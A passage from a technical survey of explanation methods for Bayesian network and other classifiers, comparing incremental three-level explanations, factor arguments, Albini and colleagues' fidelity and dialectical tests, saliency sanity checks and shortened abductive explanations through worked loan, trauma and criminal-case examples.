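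### Explanations in three levels

*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) adapts INSITE for emergency medicine, where a doctor has no time to choose thresholds. The method accepts continuous variables as well as discrete ones, and the user supplies only the findings. It produces text in three levels, so a reader can stop after the first.

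The first level lists the significant findings. Like INSITE, the method leaves out each finding in turn, but it measures the change by the Hellinger distance:

D = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of the target's values with and without the finding. INSITE's measure breaks down if a finding rules out one of the target's values, because the formula then divides by zero. The Hellinger distance always has a value between 0 and 1. It also counts a change from 0.90 to 0.91 as larger than one from 0.50 to 0.51, which suits a setting where near-certainty matters.

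The method first sets the threshold to the distance between the target's final probability and the point halfway between that probability and the prior. If fewer than half of the findings pass, it moves the halfway point closer to the final probability and tries again. In an example from Kyrimi and colleagues, six findings raise a probability from 0.097 to 0.2. The halfway point is 0.1485, and the threshold is 0.048 (their figure prints 0.48).

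| Finding left out | Probability without it | Distance from 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.009 | omitted |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.047 | omitted |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.058 | listed as conflicting |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.089 | listed as supporting |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.009 | omitted |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.050 | listed as conflicting |

The explanation of an increased risk thus gives one reason for the increase and two against it. Finding 2, which adds 0.05 to the probability, just misses the threshold. The rule guarantees a short list, but the list can be unbalanced. The rule also lacks INSITE's check for duplicated findings, so two copies of the same test result would both score zero and be left out.

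The second level adds intermediate variables. The candidates are the variables in the target's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents). The method keeps those that are unobserved and lie on an open path from a significant finding to the target, and it reports how the findings changed the probabilities of these variables. The third level lists which significant findings support or conflict with the change in each intermediate variable.

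The main example is a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in the first ten minutes of hospital care. The rules reduce the eleven variables around the target to two, the severity of tissue injury and perfusion (the supply of oxygen to the tissues). For one patient the probability of coagulopathy is 11 per cent, 14 per cent higher than for an average trauma patient. Fluids given before arrival, a low consciousness score, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury support the increase. High blood pressure, normal lactate and the absence of a long-bone fracture don't. At the second level, the probability of severe tissue injury has more than tripled, to 49 per cent, and that of normal perfusion has risen to 95 per cent.

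A doctor can see from this that the patient is badly injured but has a good oxygen supply, but must infer that the small net increase comes from two opposing changes. The text connects findings to the target and to intermediate variables, but it doesn't show whether normal perfusion raises or lowers the risk of coagulopathy.

Variables with more than two values cause a further problem at the third level. A finding may move the probabilities of some values in the same direction as the overall change and those of others in the opposite direction. The method compares the two parts and describes the finding as partially supporting or partially not supporting the change, but the text attaches this phrase to a single value. For the trauma patient, the absence of a fracture appears as partial support for severe tissue injury. A reader would probably take this to mean that an unbroken leg makes severe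 injury more likely, when the label may reflect only changes in the probabilities of the milder grades.

### Factor arguments

The methods above score findings, variables or whole conclusions. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) instead scores arguments, each of which follows one or more paths from the findings to a target. The method takes a network of discrete variables, a set of findings and a target, and lists the arguments in order of strength.

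Each step of an argument passes through one of the network's probability tables. Its effect on a variable X is

effect on X = Σ (table × changes in the premises) / Σ table

where both sums run over everything in the table except X. Dividing by the plain table removes what the table would contribute without any evidence. In the three-variable chain, the first step gives the condition 0.9 against 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. The second gives the disease 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 against 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 2.8 to 1. Both match the exact likelihood ratios.

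The strength of an argument is the logarithm of its final ratio, and templates turn each step into a sentence. A strength above 1 is worded as "strongly", 0.5 to 1 as "moderately", and 0.1 to 0.5 as "weakly". With natural logarithms, the two steps of the chain have strengths of 1.5 and 1.03, so the text would describe both the condition and the disease as strongly more likely. The reader would not learn that the evidence weakened between the first step and the second, or that the probability of the disease is only 0.24.

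If there are several paths, the method presents them together when their arguments are not independent. Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives the effect of both combined. Sevilla and colleagues give an example in which independence fails. A variable C is true only when A and B are both true, and A and B each have a probability of one half. Learning A multiplies the odds of C by 3, and so does learning B. Multiplying the two effects would give 9, which still leaves C uncertain, but A and B together make C certain. The method therefore presents them as one argument. In practice, it joins arguments only if the logarithm of the discrepancy between the multiplied and combined effects exceeds a set threshold.

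We can test the method on the loan classifier by treating it as a Bayesian network that sums over income. Suppose again that self-employment and large savings are independent and each apply to half of all applicants. By the formula, each alone multiplies the odds of high income by 2.25, so the two together should multiply them by about 5.1. They actually multiply them by 13.5. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual factor to the predicted one is 0.98, so the method presents the two inputs jointly if its threshold is below 0.98.

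Three paths lead to approval. Each input has a path through income, and self-employment also has a direct one. The probability of approval starts at 0.45, or odds of 0.82.

| How the paths are grouped | Effects on the odds of approval | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| three separate arguments | 1.48, 1.48, 0.54 | 0.49 |
| both income paths joined | 2.52, 0.54 | 0.53 |
| exact result | – | 0.55 |

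With three separate arguments, the effects add up to a refusal, although the classifier approves the applicant. Joining the two income paths corrects this. A threshold between 0.04 and 0.14 joins them but keeps the direct penalty for self-employment separate, so the explanation has one argument that high income favours approval and another that self-employment counts against it.

Even the better grouping misses the exact result, because the formula is a heuristic. Sevilla and colleagues state that it has no clear meaning in probability theory. They measured its error on seven published networks with 5 to 37 variables, using 200 random queries on each. The probabilities implied by the arguments had rank correlations of at least 0.92 with those from a standard inference algorithm. But the average error was between 0.07 and 0.14, and the method tended to overestimate the arguments' strength.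 For comparison, the finding in the three-variable chain changed the probability of the disease by 0.14 in total. The method is therefore more reliable for ranking arguments than for explaining a particular probability.

### Findings that interact

The criminal case shows how differently the methods treat explaining away. Suppose the report confirms a motive, the DNA matches, and the suspect has an identical twin. The probability of guilt is then 0.13. It would be 0.03 without the report, 0.94 without the twin, and still 0.13 without the match, because the twin already makes a match certain.

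The three-level method leaves out one finding at a time, as does INSITE when time is short, and this gives the match no importance. The explanation lists the report as a reason for suspicion and the twin as a reason against it. Without the match, however, the twin has nothing to do with the crime, so a reader would reasonably find the explanation baffling. INSITE's check does not help, because leaving out the rejected match changes nothing. If INSITE tests every subset, it finds that the report alone accounts for the result, since the match and the twin cancel. That is correct, but a detective who has just received a DNA match will want to know why it made no difference.

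The support graph includes all three findings as premises of a single conclusion, and its strength correctly falls from 409 to 1 to 4.1 to 1 when the twin is taken into account. Sevilla and colleagues object that arguments of this kind don't separate the effects of the different premises, and here the graph doesn't show that the twin has neutralised the match. The conclusion also depends on the measure used. The likelihood ratio supports the conclusion that the suspect committed the crime, because the evidence as a whole made guilt more probable, but the posterior odds support the conclusion that the suspect did not.

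Factor arguments come closest to the reasoning a person would want, because the independence test can put the match and the twin in one argument. Their contrastive template suits this argument because it first gives what the common effect would usually suggest and then what the other cause changes. But the joint argument has zero strength, so a list of only the strongest arguments would leave it out.

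The formula also badly underrates the match when it is unknown whether the suspect has a twin. The match should favor guilt by 100 to 1, but the formula gives 2 to 1 because it weights "twin" and "no twin" equally in the table, although only one suspect in a hundred has a twin. The formula will underrate any finding with a rare alternative cause in the same way. The problem did not arise in the loan example because both inputs were equally likely to be 0 or 1.

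### Several paths from one finding

For the approved loan applicant, self-employment directly lowers the probability of approval but raises it by the same amount through income. Leaving out the applicant's employment therefore keeps the probability at 0.55, and both INSITE and the three-level method discard it as insignificant.

In the three-level explanation, this omission carries over to the intermediate variable. Kyrimi and colleagues select the significant findings by their effect on the target, then use the same list for every intermediate variable. The second level would show that the probability of high income rose from 0.4 to 0.9, and the third would list large savings as the only reason, even though savings alone would have raised it to just 0.6. Selecting the findings separately for each intermediate variable would fix this with little extra work, but Kyrimi and colleagues chose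 not to, for simplicity and consistency.

The support graph keeps both routes, showing employment once under income and once directly under approval. It gives each conclusion a single strength, 13.5 to 1 for high income and 1.5 to 1 for approval, so a reader can see that employment affects approval by two routes but not that their effects are opposed. Only the factor arguments give the direct penalty a separate value.

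### Computing costs

Much of the computing time goes into rerunning the network on altered findings, and each run can be slow when the network is large and densely connected.

| Method | Work needed |
|---|---|
| INSITE | one run for each finding or each subset of findings, then one or more for each link tested |
| Support graphs | up to n × 2ⁿ nodes for n variables, but only n if no two variables have more than one path between them |
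| Three levels | one run for each finding, one with all findings and one with none |
| Factor arguments | one calculation for each combination of paths |

Each anaesthesia case in Suermondt and Cooper's trial had nine monitor readings. Testing the readings one at a time takes nine runs, and testing every subset takes about 500. Šutovský reports that INSITE could handle the 37-variable anaesthesia network in a reasonable time, although its worst-case running time grows exponentially. The three-level method needs the least computation because each run also gives the new probabilities of all the intermediate variables, so the second and third levels need no further runs.

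For 20 variables, a support graph has at most 20 nodes if the network has no alternative paths, but otherwise it can have up to about 21 million. Timmer and colleagues expect the graphs for real networks to stay far below that limit, since most variables have few neighbours. The same graph can be used when the evidence changes, which matters in a legal case that develops over months.

Factor arguments scale worst because the number of paths can grow as the factorial of the number of variables, and the number of combinations of paths grows exponentially with the number of paths. Sevilla and colleagues recommend the method for networks of about 20 variables with few alternative paths. They also limit each argument to two paths, so the method can miss an interaction among three or more findings. Allowing up to four paths took much longer and did not significantly reduce the error.

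## Testing whether an explanation matches the classifier's internal workings

Sevilla and colleagues measured the error of their factor arguments by comparing the probabilities the arguments implied with the exact ones. This comparison can't show whether the classifier took the same steps as the argument, because different steps can lead to the same probabilities. Albini and colleagues propose three tests that examine the content of an explanation rather than the probabilities it implies.

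### Fidelity and descriptive accuracy

Fidelity is how well an explanation reproduces the classifier's outputs. It can be measured by using the explanation to predict those outputs for a set of cases and counting the disagreements. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation's content matches the classifier's internal workings.

The second term, descriptive accuracy, comes from *Interpretable machine learning* by Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019). They define it as the degree to which a method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models", and contrast it with predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data. If the loan classifier's income table is badly wrong about self-employed people, an explanation that reports the table correctly is still descriptively accurate. Murdoch and colleagues also require relevancy, meaning that the explanation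 gives a particular audience insight into its problem. They suggest that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when someone is auditing a model for fairness.

Their definition is broad enough to include fidelity, since the relation between inputs and outputs is also something a model has learned. Albini and colleagues narrow it to the model's internal workings, and on that reading an explanation can have perfect fidelity without matching those workings at all. The small decision tree that returns the same four probabilities as the loan classifier has perfect fidelity, but it lacks the classifier's judgement about income. More test cases would not expose this mismatch, because there are only four kinds of applicant and the tree gives the same probability as the classifier for each.

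By contrast, the four labelled links for the same applicant describe the classifier correctly, but nobody could calculate the probability of 0.55 from them, so there is no fidelity to measure.

Researchers also use "faithfulness" for a looser check, in which they delete the words or features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. These checks also treat the classifier as a black box, and their results don't always agree. Albini and colleagues cite a comparison of six such measures for language models in which the best explanation method by one measure could be the worst by another.

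### The three tests

Each test treats an explanation as a list R of links. For a link from x to y, let p be the probability of y's current value, and let p(v) be the probability of that value after changing x to another value v.

| Test | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| naive | for every link in R, p(v) ≠ p for some v | everything in the explanation has some effect |
| structural | R ⊆ SD | every link in the explanation is in the structural description SD |
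| dialectical | for every support, p > p(v) for all v; for every attack, p < p(v) for all v | every other value of a supporting variable lowers the probability of the target's current value, and every other value of an attacking variable raises it |

Any explanation that passes the dialectical test also passes the naive one:

1. If a link passes the dialectical test, then either p > p(v) for all v or p < p(v) for all v.
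2. Since x has at least one other value, p(v) ≠ p for some v, which is the naive test.

An explanation that passes the naive test can still fail the dialectical test. In the earlier example, the lender records savings as small, medium or large, and the corresponding probabilities of high income are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For an applicant with medium savings, the link from savings to income passes the naive test, but it fails the dialectical test both as a support and as an attack. The explanation satisfies the dialectical test only if it omits the link.

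The SHAP explanation of the approved loan, with soft passing, gives employment a score of −0.025 and savings a score of +0.125. Treating the negative score as an attack and the positive one as a support gives these results:

| Link | Naive | Structural | Dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to Y (attack) | fails: 0.55 with either value of A | passes | fails: changing A does not raise 0.55 |
| B to Y (support) | passes: 0.55 falls to 0.25 | fails: the classifier has no such link | passes |

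Each link fails at least one test, and the two links fail for unrelated reasons.

In the financial example of Albini and colleagues, SHAP's misleading score for the currency devaluation fails the naive test. (Their table puts the probability of the problematic event at 0.60, although their text gives it as 1.) The same table shows a second failure, which they don't mention. SHAP gives a healthy housing market a score of −0.05, but the probability of the event would still be 0.60 if the market were unhealthy. An unhealthy market would raise the probability of an intermediate variable, a drop in consumer confidence, from 0.60 to 1. But the classifier already predicts that drop, so the value it passes on under hard passing wouldn't change.

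### What stays fixed during a test

All the labelled links for the approved loan applicant pass the structural test. The links from employment to income, from savings to income and from income to approval also pass the other two tests. The attack from employment on approval passes those two tests only if the income judgement stays fixed when employment changes.

When income is recomputed, as in the notation of Albini and colleagues, the attack fails the dialectical test with hard passing and even the naive test with soft passing. In their verbal description of the dialectical test, however, the other variables that affect the target keep their values.

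A SHAP explanation should be tested by rerunning the classifier, because it leaves out income and its scores have to cover every route. An explanation that shows the route through income on separate links should be tested with the other influencers held fixed. So the same label on the same link can be wrong in one explanation and right in the other.

Calling all three tests measures of descriptive accuracy raises a related difficulty. For a link from an input to the output, the naive and dialectical tests only require rerunning the classifier, so they give the same result for the loan classifier and for a lookup table of its outputs. Only the structural test distinguishes the two. Albini and colleagues write that no formal version of descriptive accuracy can be completely independent of the model, yet two of their three tests apply to any probabilistic classifier. An input-output explanation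 that passes those two tests accurately describes the classifier's behaviour near one case, which is useful but closer to fidelity than to descriptive accuracy. The tests examine more of the classifier's internal workings when an explanation includes intermediate variables, because those variables then have to be set directly.

### Explanations that pass by construction

Albini and colleagues also define a form of explanation that passes all three tests, called a dialectically accurate relational explanation (DARX). For any classifier with a known structure, they apply what is essentially Rago and colleagues' monotonic test to every link in the structural description and keep only the links that get a label.

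For the loan applicant, with the other influencers held fixed, DARX gives the same four labels as before. In the financial example, it omits the devaluation and shows the healthy housing market attacking the drop in consumer confidence, which is where the market has its effect.

DARX's perfect score is weak evidence that it is useful, because its definition repeats the conditions of the tests. Deleting every link that fails would give SHAP the same score. For the loan applicant, this would delete both links, and the resulting empty explanation would also pass all three tests. Albini and colleagues leave for future work the corresponding requirement of completeness, that anything absent from an explanation must be irrelevant.

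The tests also check each link separately and don't check whether it leads to the result the user wants explained. In the weather model, wind affects the decision to play outside but not the rain prediction. An explanation of the rain prediction that contained only the link from wind to playing outside could pass every test.

Albini and colleagues present DARX as proof that a method can meet their requirements, and say they are not trying to advance the explanation of Bayesian networks. They separately examined, in a small user study, whether readers understand supports and attacks in the way the dialectical test assumes.

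Like the monotonic test, DARX needs only about one call to the classifier for each value of each variable. In Albini and colleagues' experiments, a single prediction took between 3 microseconds and 436 milliseconds. At the slowest speed, DARX would take about 44 seconds for a classifier whose variables have 100 values in total.

### How often LIME and SHAP fail

The experiments covered seven classifiers. Shuttle and German used naive Bayes, and California used tree-augmented naive Bayes. Insurance and Child were chains of Bayesian network classifiers, while HELOC and LC, both built on consumer credit data, were chains of decision trees. Albini and colleagues computed the average percentage of links in each explanation that failed each test, using 100 cases per classifier.

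| Data set | SHAP naive | SHAP structural | SHAP dialectical | LIME naive | LIME structural | LIME dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0% | 0% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% | 17.1% |
| German | 0% | 0% | 54.6% | 0% | 0% | 49.6% |
| California | 0% | 0% | 16.8% | 0% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Insurance | 0% | 67.1% | 78.8% | 59.6% | 89.3% | 93.1% |
| Child | 0% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 63.7% | 89.6% | 91.2% |
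| HELOC | 51.8% | 100% | 94.4% | 62.2% | 100% | 97.9% |
| LC | 16.2% | 100% | 94.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 98.6% |

The second table gives the rates for SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME, which score each step of the classifier separately. Both methods pass the structural test by design. On the first three data sets, which have no intermediate variables, they are the same as ordinary SHAP and LIME.

| Data set | SDA-SHAP naive | SDA-SHAP dialectical | SDA-LIME naive | SDA-LIME dialectical |
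|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0% | 41.8% | 0% | 42.6% |
| Child | 0% | 21.2% | 0% | 21.2% |
| HELOC | 25.6% | 77.9% | 31.2% | 82.1% |
| LC | 0% | 52.3% | 0% | 57.6% |

The paper's text reports no failures on the naive test for SHAP or either step-by-step variant, but its figures show that SHAP failed on both chains of decision trees and that both variants failed on HELOC. In an average SHAP explanation for HELOC, more than half of the links came from inputs that would have made no difference if changed alone.

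The structural rates reflect the classifiers more than they reflect LIME and SHAP. A rate of 100 per cent means that none of the links in the explanations existed in the classifier. This must happen in a chain whose inputs all feed intermediate variables, because LIME and SHAP only draw links from inputs to results. LIME's higher rates on Insurance and Child probably come from the inputs it listed that had no effect, since most of those would have no link to the result either.

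The dialectical rates count both wrong signs and signs given to links with no consistent direction, like the one from medium savings to income. Earlier results from Rago and colleagues suggest that such links are common. In their naive Bayes classifier for the German credit data, 48.4 per cent of the influences had no monotonic label, so any method that labelled them would fail. If the classifier in this experiment was similar, wrong signs account for only a small part of the 50 to 55 per cent failure rates. The rates for SDA-SHAP and SDA-LIME on Child are identical to two decimal places, which also suggests that both methods failed on links where no label could have passed.

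A wrong sign is an error, but a positive score for medium savings may be correct relative to small savings or to the average applicant. In that case, the score could stay in the explanation if the comparison were stated. Counting both as violations overstates the faults of LIME and SHAP for readers who understand what a score compares.

Scoring each step separately cut SHAP's rate of dialectical failures from 75.4 to 21.2 per cent on Child and from 94.5 to 52.3 per cent on LC. Part of this improvement comes from testing a different set of links. Each rate is also a percentage of the links in the explanation, which favours a method that lists a few links that are unlikely to fail over one that tries to give a full explanation.

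### What the tests require

The structural test is only as reliable as the structural description it uses. For the chains of decision trees, the description records which trees feed which others, but not the steps within each tree. If a lender described the whole loan classifier as a single box, with links from A and B to Y, SHAP's link from savings to approval would pass the test. An auditor using this test therefore has to obtain the description independently or check it against the code.

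A Bayesian network can also produce a description that doesn't match the order of computation. Albini and colleagues link each classified variable to the variables in its Markov boundary. If the loan classifier is a network with two classified variables, M and Y, the boundary of M includes Y because Y is a child of M. A link from approval to income would therefore pass the structural test, although the classifier never uses approval to work out income. A chain avoids this problem because its order determines which results feed into which.

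The tests also require discrete variables, so Albini and colleagues divide continuous ones into ranges. The number of ranges affects the dialectical test. If the probability of high income rises steadily with savings, only the lowest and highest ranges can have a label. Dividing savings into more ranges puts more applicants in the middle ranges, where every label fails, even though the classifier's treatment of savings has hardly changed.

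Changing one variable at a time causes a different problem when reasons duplicate each other, because the test treats a redundant reason as if it were irrelevant. In the earlier variant of the income table, self-employment or large savings alone is enough for a 0.9 probability of high income. If an applicant has both, changing either one leaves the probability at 0.9. An explanation that lists both inputs therefore fails the naive test on each, although no other inputs account for the high probability.

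Each result also applies to only one applicant, since a label can switch from one applicant to the next. An explanation of how the classifier generally treats self-employment would need to be tested on many applicants.

### Randomisation tests

A well-known check for image classifiers needs no structural description. Its subject is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map cannot help anyone debug a network if it stays the same when the network's learned parameters are gone. They proposed two tests:

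- In the model randomisation test, they replaced the trained parameters with random ones and compared the new map with the original. One version started at the output layer and worked down to the input, and another randomised a single layer at a time.
- In the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

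Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of a classifier and checked whether its explanation maps changed. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even after every layer was randomised. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a viewer can easily mistake highlighted edges for the classifier's reasons.

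With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost at once. The method roughly multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shape of the bird shows through whatever the gradient is. Someone judging the maps by eye would have missed the change in sign.

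Tests that randomise the model's parameters detect explanations that don't depend on the model, which is a more basic failure than any the structural test checks for. They can't detect a method that depends only on outputs, because randomising the parameters changes the outputs too. Suppose the four entries in the loan classifier's income table become 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The SHAP scores for the first applicant's probability of approval change from −0.025 and +0.125 to about −0.24 and −0.06. SHAP passes the test because its scores change, although it still gives no information about income.

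Detecting that omission requires the opposite experiment, which changes the classifier's internals but keeps its outputs the same. When the lookup table replaces the loan classifier, the SHAP scores do not change, as implementation invariance requires, but the DARX explanation goes from four links to one, in which large savings support approval.

Later work questioned how much a failed randomisation test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. It trained networks to classify only one object, such as a digit or a shape, in pictures containing more than one. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for a random network, so it passed the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version that starts at the output layer. The tests remain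 in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in images, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the layer-by-layer version to check a new image classifier.

According to the 2021 paper, nobody knows what the correct saliency map is. Bayesian network classifiers have a clear advantage here because we can judge an explanation against their links and tables.

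### Later work on neural networks

Two papers from 2025 apply parts of this approach to neural networks. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* builds an explanation from an exchange between two software agents, which take turns adding features of an image as arguments for or against a classification. A new argument's strength is how much it changes an agent's evaluation. The paper proves that the resulting explanations satisfy dialectical monotonicity, a property closely related to the dialectical test. As with DARX, the proof follows from how the method defines supports and attacks, so it does not show how much of the network the exchange captures.

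*ILLC* (2025) measures fidelity and structure separately. It concerns explanations that merge a network's hidden neurons into a smaller number of clusters, and it computes two errors over a set of cases:

input-output error = Σ weight × (original output − compressed output)²

structural error = Σ weight × (activation of a neuron − activation of its cluster)²

where the structural error also runs over all the hidden neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations of 0.2 and 0.8 and each feeds the output with a weight of 1. Merging them into one cluster with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 leaves their total contribution at 1, so the input-output error for this case is zero. The structural error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Unlike the three tests, this measure gives partial credit, and it works on neurons without names. But a low structural error shows only that each cluster's activation is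 close to those of its neurons, and a reader would still have to find out what the cluster represents.

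## What is lost when an explanation is shortened

Albini and colleagues' three tests measure only correctness, which requires every effect in the explanation to be real. Even an explanation with no links passes them. Completeness requires every real effect in the classifier to appear in the explanation. Shortening an explanation usually makes it less complete, and a reader can then draw false conclusions from links that are all true.

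### Correct graphs with missing effects

Potyka and colleagues examine this conflict in graphs that describe a whole classifier instead of a single case. The nodes are the inputs and possible outputs, and each link is a support or an attack. In a graph for credit decisions, income might support approval and existing debts might attack it. When inputs are 0 or 1, an input supports an output if changing it from 0 to 1 makes the output more probable for every combination of the other inputs, and attacks the output if the change always makes it less probable.

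This rule produces only correct links, but it can leave out a lot. With soft passing, the loan classifier's graph shows only that savings support approval. Self-employment lowers the probability of approval only when savings are small, so it gets no link, and someone reading the graph would conclude that employment never matters.

The XOR function from the first section is an extreme case. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if B is 0, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if B is 1. The same is true of B. Neither input's effect has a constant sign, so the correct graph has no links, although the two inputs fully determine the output. Potyka and colleagues expect milder versions in real data. For example, an applicant's education may matter to a lender when the applicant's income is low, as a recent graduate's might be, but not when it is high.

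Labels for a single case avoid the empty graph. When A = 1 and B = 0, changing either input turns the output from 1 to 0, so both inputs support the current value. Both inputs also support the current value in the other three cases, so the labels never show that the effect of one input depends on the other's value.

A single continuous input can cause the same trouble. Suppose x measures how far a reading is from normal, and a classifier gives the probability of an anomaly as

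C(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x²))

The probability of an anomaly is 0.50 at x = 0, about 0.73 at −1 and 1, and about 0.98 at −2 and 2. Raising x makes an anomaly less probable when x is below zero and more probable when it is above zero, so neither label is correct for every value of x. Health risks often follow this pattern. For example, both low and high blood pressure can be warning signs.

### What the remedies cost

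Potyka and colleagues suggest adding nodes that stand for combinations of inputs. For XOR, one node could mean "A is 1 and B is 0" and another "B is 1 and A is 0", and each would support an output of 1. This approach can require many nodes. The 16 votes in the congressional data form 120 pairs with four combinations each, which makes 480 nodes, and groups of three would add more.

A joint link avoids the extra nodes by starting at several inputs and carrying a formula, such as "exactly one of these". This keeps the graph small, but the reader has to work through the formulas, and a long enough formula only restates part of the classifier in another notation.

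For a continuous input, the remedy is to split it into ranges. Two ranges that meet at zero are enough for the anomaly classifier. Finding the right boundaries is fairly easy for a collection of decision trees, because the trees already contain every point where their output can change. It is much harder for a large neural network. If a range is too wide, its label can be wrong. Between −1 and 2, for example, the probability rises overall from 0.73 to 0.98, but it first drops to 0.50. Very narrow ranges make this less likely but make the graph longer.

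A classifier's own intermediate variables can also solve the problem. If we apply Potyka and colleagues' rule to each table of the loan classifier separately, all four links get a constant sign. Self-employment makes high income more likely at both levels of savings and approval less likely at both levels of income. Including the income judgement increases the number of links in the graph from one to four.

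XOR works similarly if the classifier first predicts OR, because OR then always raises the final result and each input always lowers it directly. The links from the inputs to OR need a slightly weaker rule that allows ties, since A doesn't change OR when B is already 1.

Potyka and colleagues conjecture that a graph with one node per input can be both correct and complete only if each input pushes the output in the same direction whatever the other inputs are. They have not proved it, partly because completeness still lacks a rigorous definition. If a model does not meet this condition, one can still add detail to the graph until it matches the model exactly. Many neural networks have an exact equivalent as a graph of weighted supports and attacks, but that graph is as hard to read as the network.

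### When every link is true and the reader is still wrong

Suppose the explanation for the approved loan applicant leaves out the direct link from employment to approval. The three remaining links are all correct. Self-employment and large savings support the judgement of high income, and high income supports approval. But a reader would naturally infer that the applicant's chances would fall without self-employment, when with soft passing the probability of approval would stay at 0.55.

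We can measure the error by calculating the approval probabilities that the shortened explanation implies. When a link is missing, we calculate its target from the value the source variable had before the change. Without the link from A to Y, we still calculate approval as if the applicant were self-employed, so changing A to 0 gives an approval probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The table shows the implied probability after each possible change to this applicant.

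| Links in the explanation | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four (the classifier) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| without A to Y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| without A to M | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| without either | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Leaving out either of the two links from employment leads to one wrong decision, but leaving out both leads to none. The two effects of employment cancel for this applicant, so omitting both is more accurate than showing only one. A method that drops the weakest links one at a time could easily stop after dropping just one of these two, which would leave a misleading explanation.

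Omissions like this are plausible. The counterfactual labels from the earlier section mark the three helpful links but leave out the direct penalty, as would any explanation that listed only the reasons in favour of a decision. The tests from the previous section would not detect the omission.

The harm done by the omission depends on how the classifier passes on its results. With hard passing, removing self-employment lowers the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.4, so the reader who expected a refusal would be right.

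### Shorter lists of inputs with a known error rate

Work on explanations that name only inputs has a way to control what shortening costs. Prime-implicant, or abductive, explanations guarantee the prediction but can be long. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, study a version that accepts a shorter list if it fixes the prediction with at least a chosen probability δ. For a set S of inputs, they compute

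share(S) = (matching cases with the same prediction) / (all matching cases)

where a matching case has the same values as the actual case for every input in S. The set is acceptable if its share is at least δ, and δ = 1 brings back the full guarantee.

One example is a decision tree with three inputs and 32 possible cases. Fixing two of the inputs guarantees the prediction. If only one is fixed, 15 of the 16 matching cases, or 0.9375, get the same prediction. The explanation can shrink from two inputs to one if the required share, δ, is 0.93.

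To find a short list, Izza and colleagues start with all the inputs and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the share stays at or above δ. But fixing an additional input can lower the share. For example, the loan classifier with hard passing refuses everyone except self-employed applicants with large savings. For a refused applicant who is self-employed with small savings, three of the four possible cases lead to refusal when nothing is fixed, so the share is 0.75. Fixing only self-employment lowers it to 0.5, and fixing only small savings raises it to 1.

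With δ = 0.7, the order of removal matters. If the algorithm tries to remove savings first, it has to keep them, because employment alone has a share of only 0.5. It then removes employment, leaving savings as the explanation. A second pass would remove savings too, leaving an empty list. Izza and colleagues' experiments rarely produced a related exception, in which no single input can be removed but the list still contains a smaller acceptable set.

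One weakness of the guarantee is that an empty list can satisfy it. If a lender refuses 95 per cent of all possible applicants, a list that names no inputs meets a threshold of 0.93 as an explanation of a refusal. A short list therefore explains a decision only if the threshold is well above the overall rate of that decision.

The share also depends on the population used to calculate it. Izza and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent and that all their values are equally common. For the approved applicant under hard passing, large savings alone then have a share of 0.5. But suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of applicants are self-employed and that 80 per cent of them have large savings, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Four fifths of the applicants with large savings are then self-employed, so the share rises to 0.8. A lender that quotes such a figure should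 say which population it refers to.

Koriche and colleagues illustrate the appeal of the approach with another invented loan. Guaranteeing approval might require six conditions, including citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio and time in employment. If the explanation gives only income and the debt ratio, perhaps 2 per cent of the applicants who meet both conditions would be refused. The explanation is much shorter and the error rate is small, but that rate is an average. The refused applicants could all be non-citizens, and the short version doesn't mention citizenship.

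Finding the shortest acceptable list takes a lot of computation. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that it is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also cite proofs that getting close to the shortest length is hard. Izza and colleagues' one-by-one method is fast for decision trees because it only looks for a list from which no single input can be removed, which may not be the shortest.

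### Leaving out intermediate variables

The guarantee for a list of inputs concerns only the prediction, so it gives no reason to include or omit the income judgement.

*Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) defines a property that does concern intermediate variables. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) explanation is the most probable value of the output given the evidence. It is MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if learning that variable's value, whatever it is, would not change the explanation.

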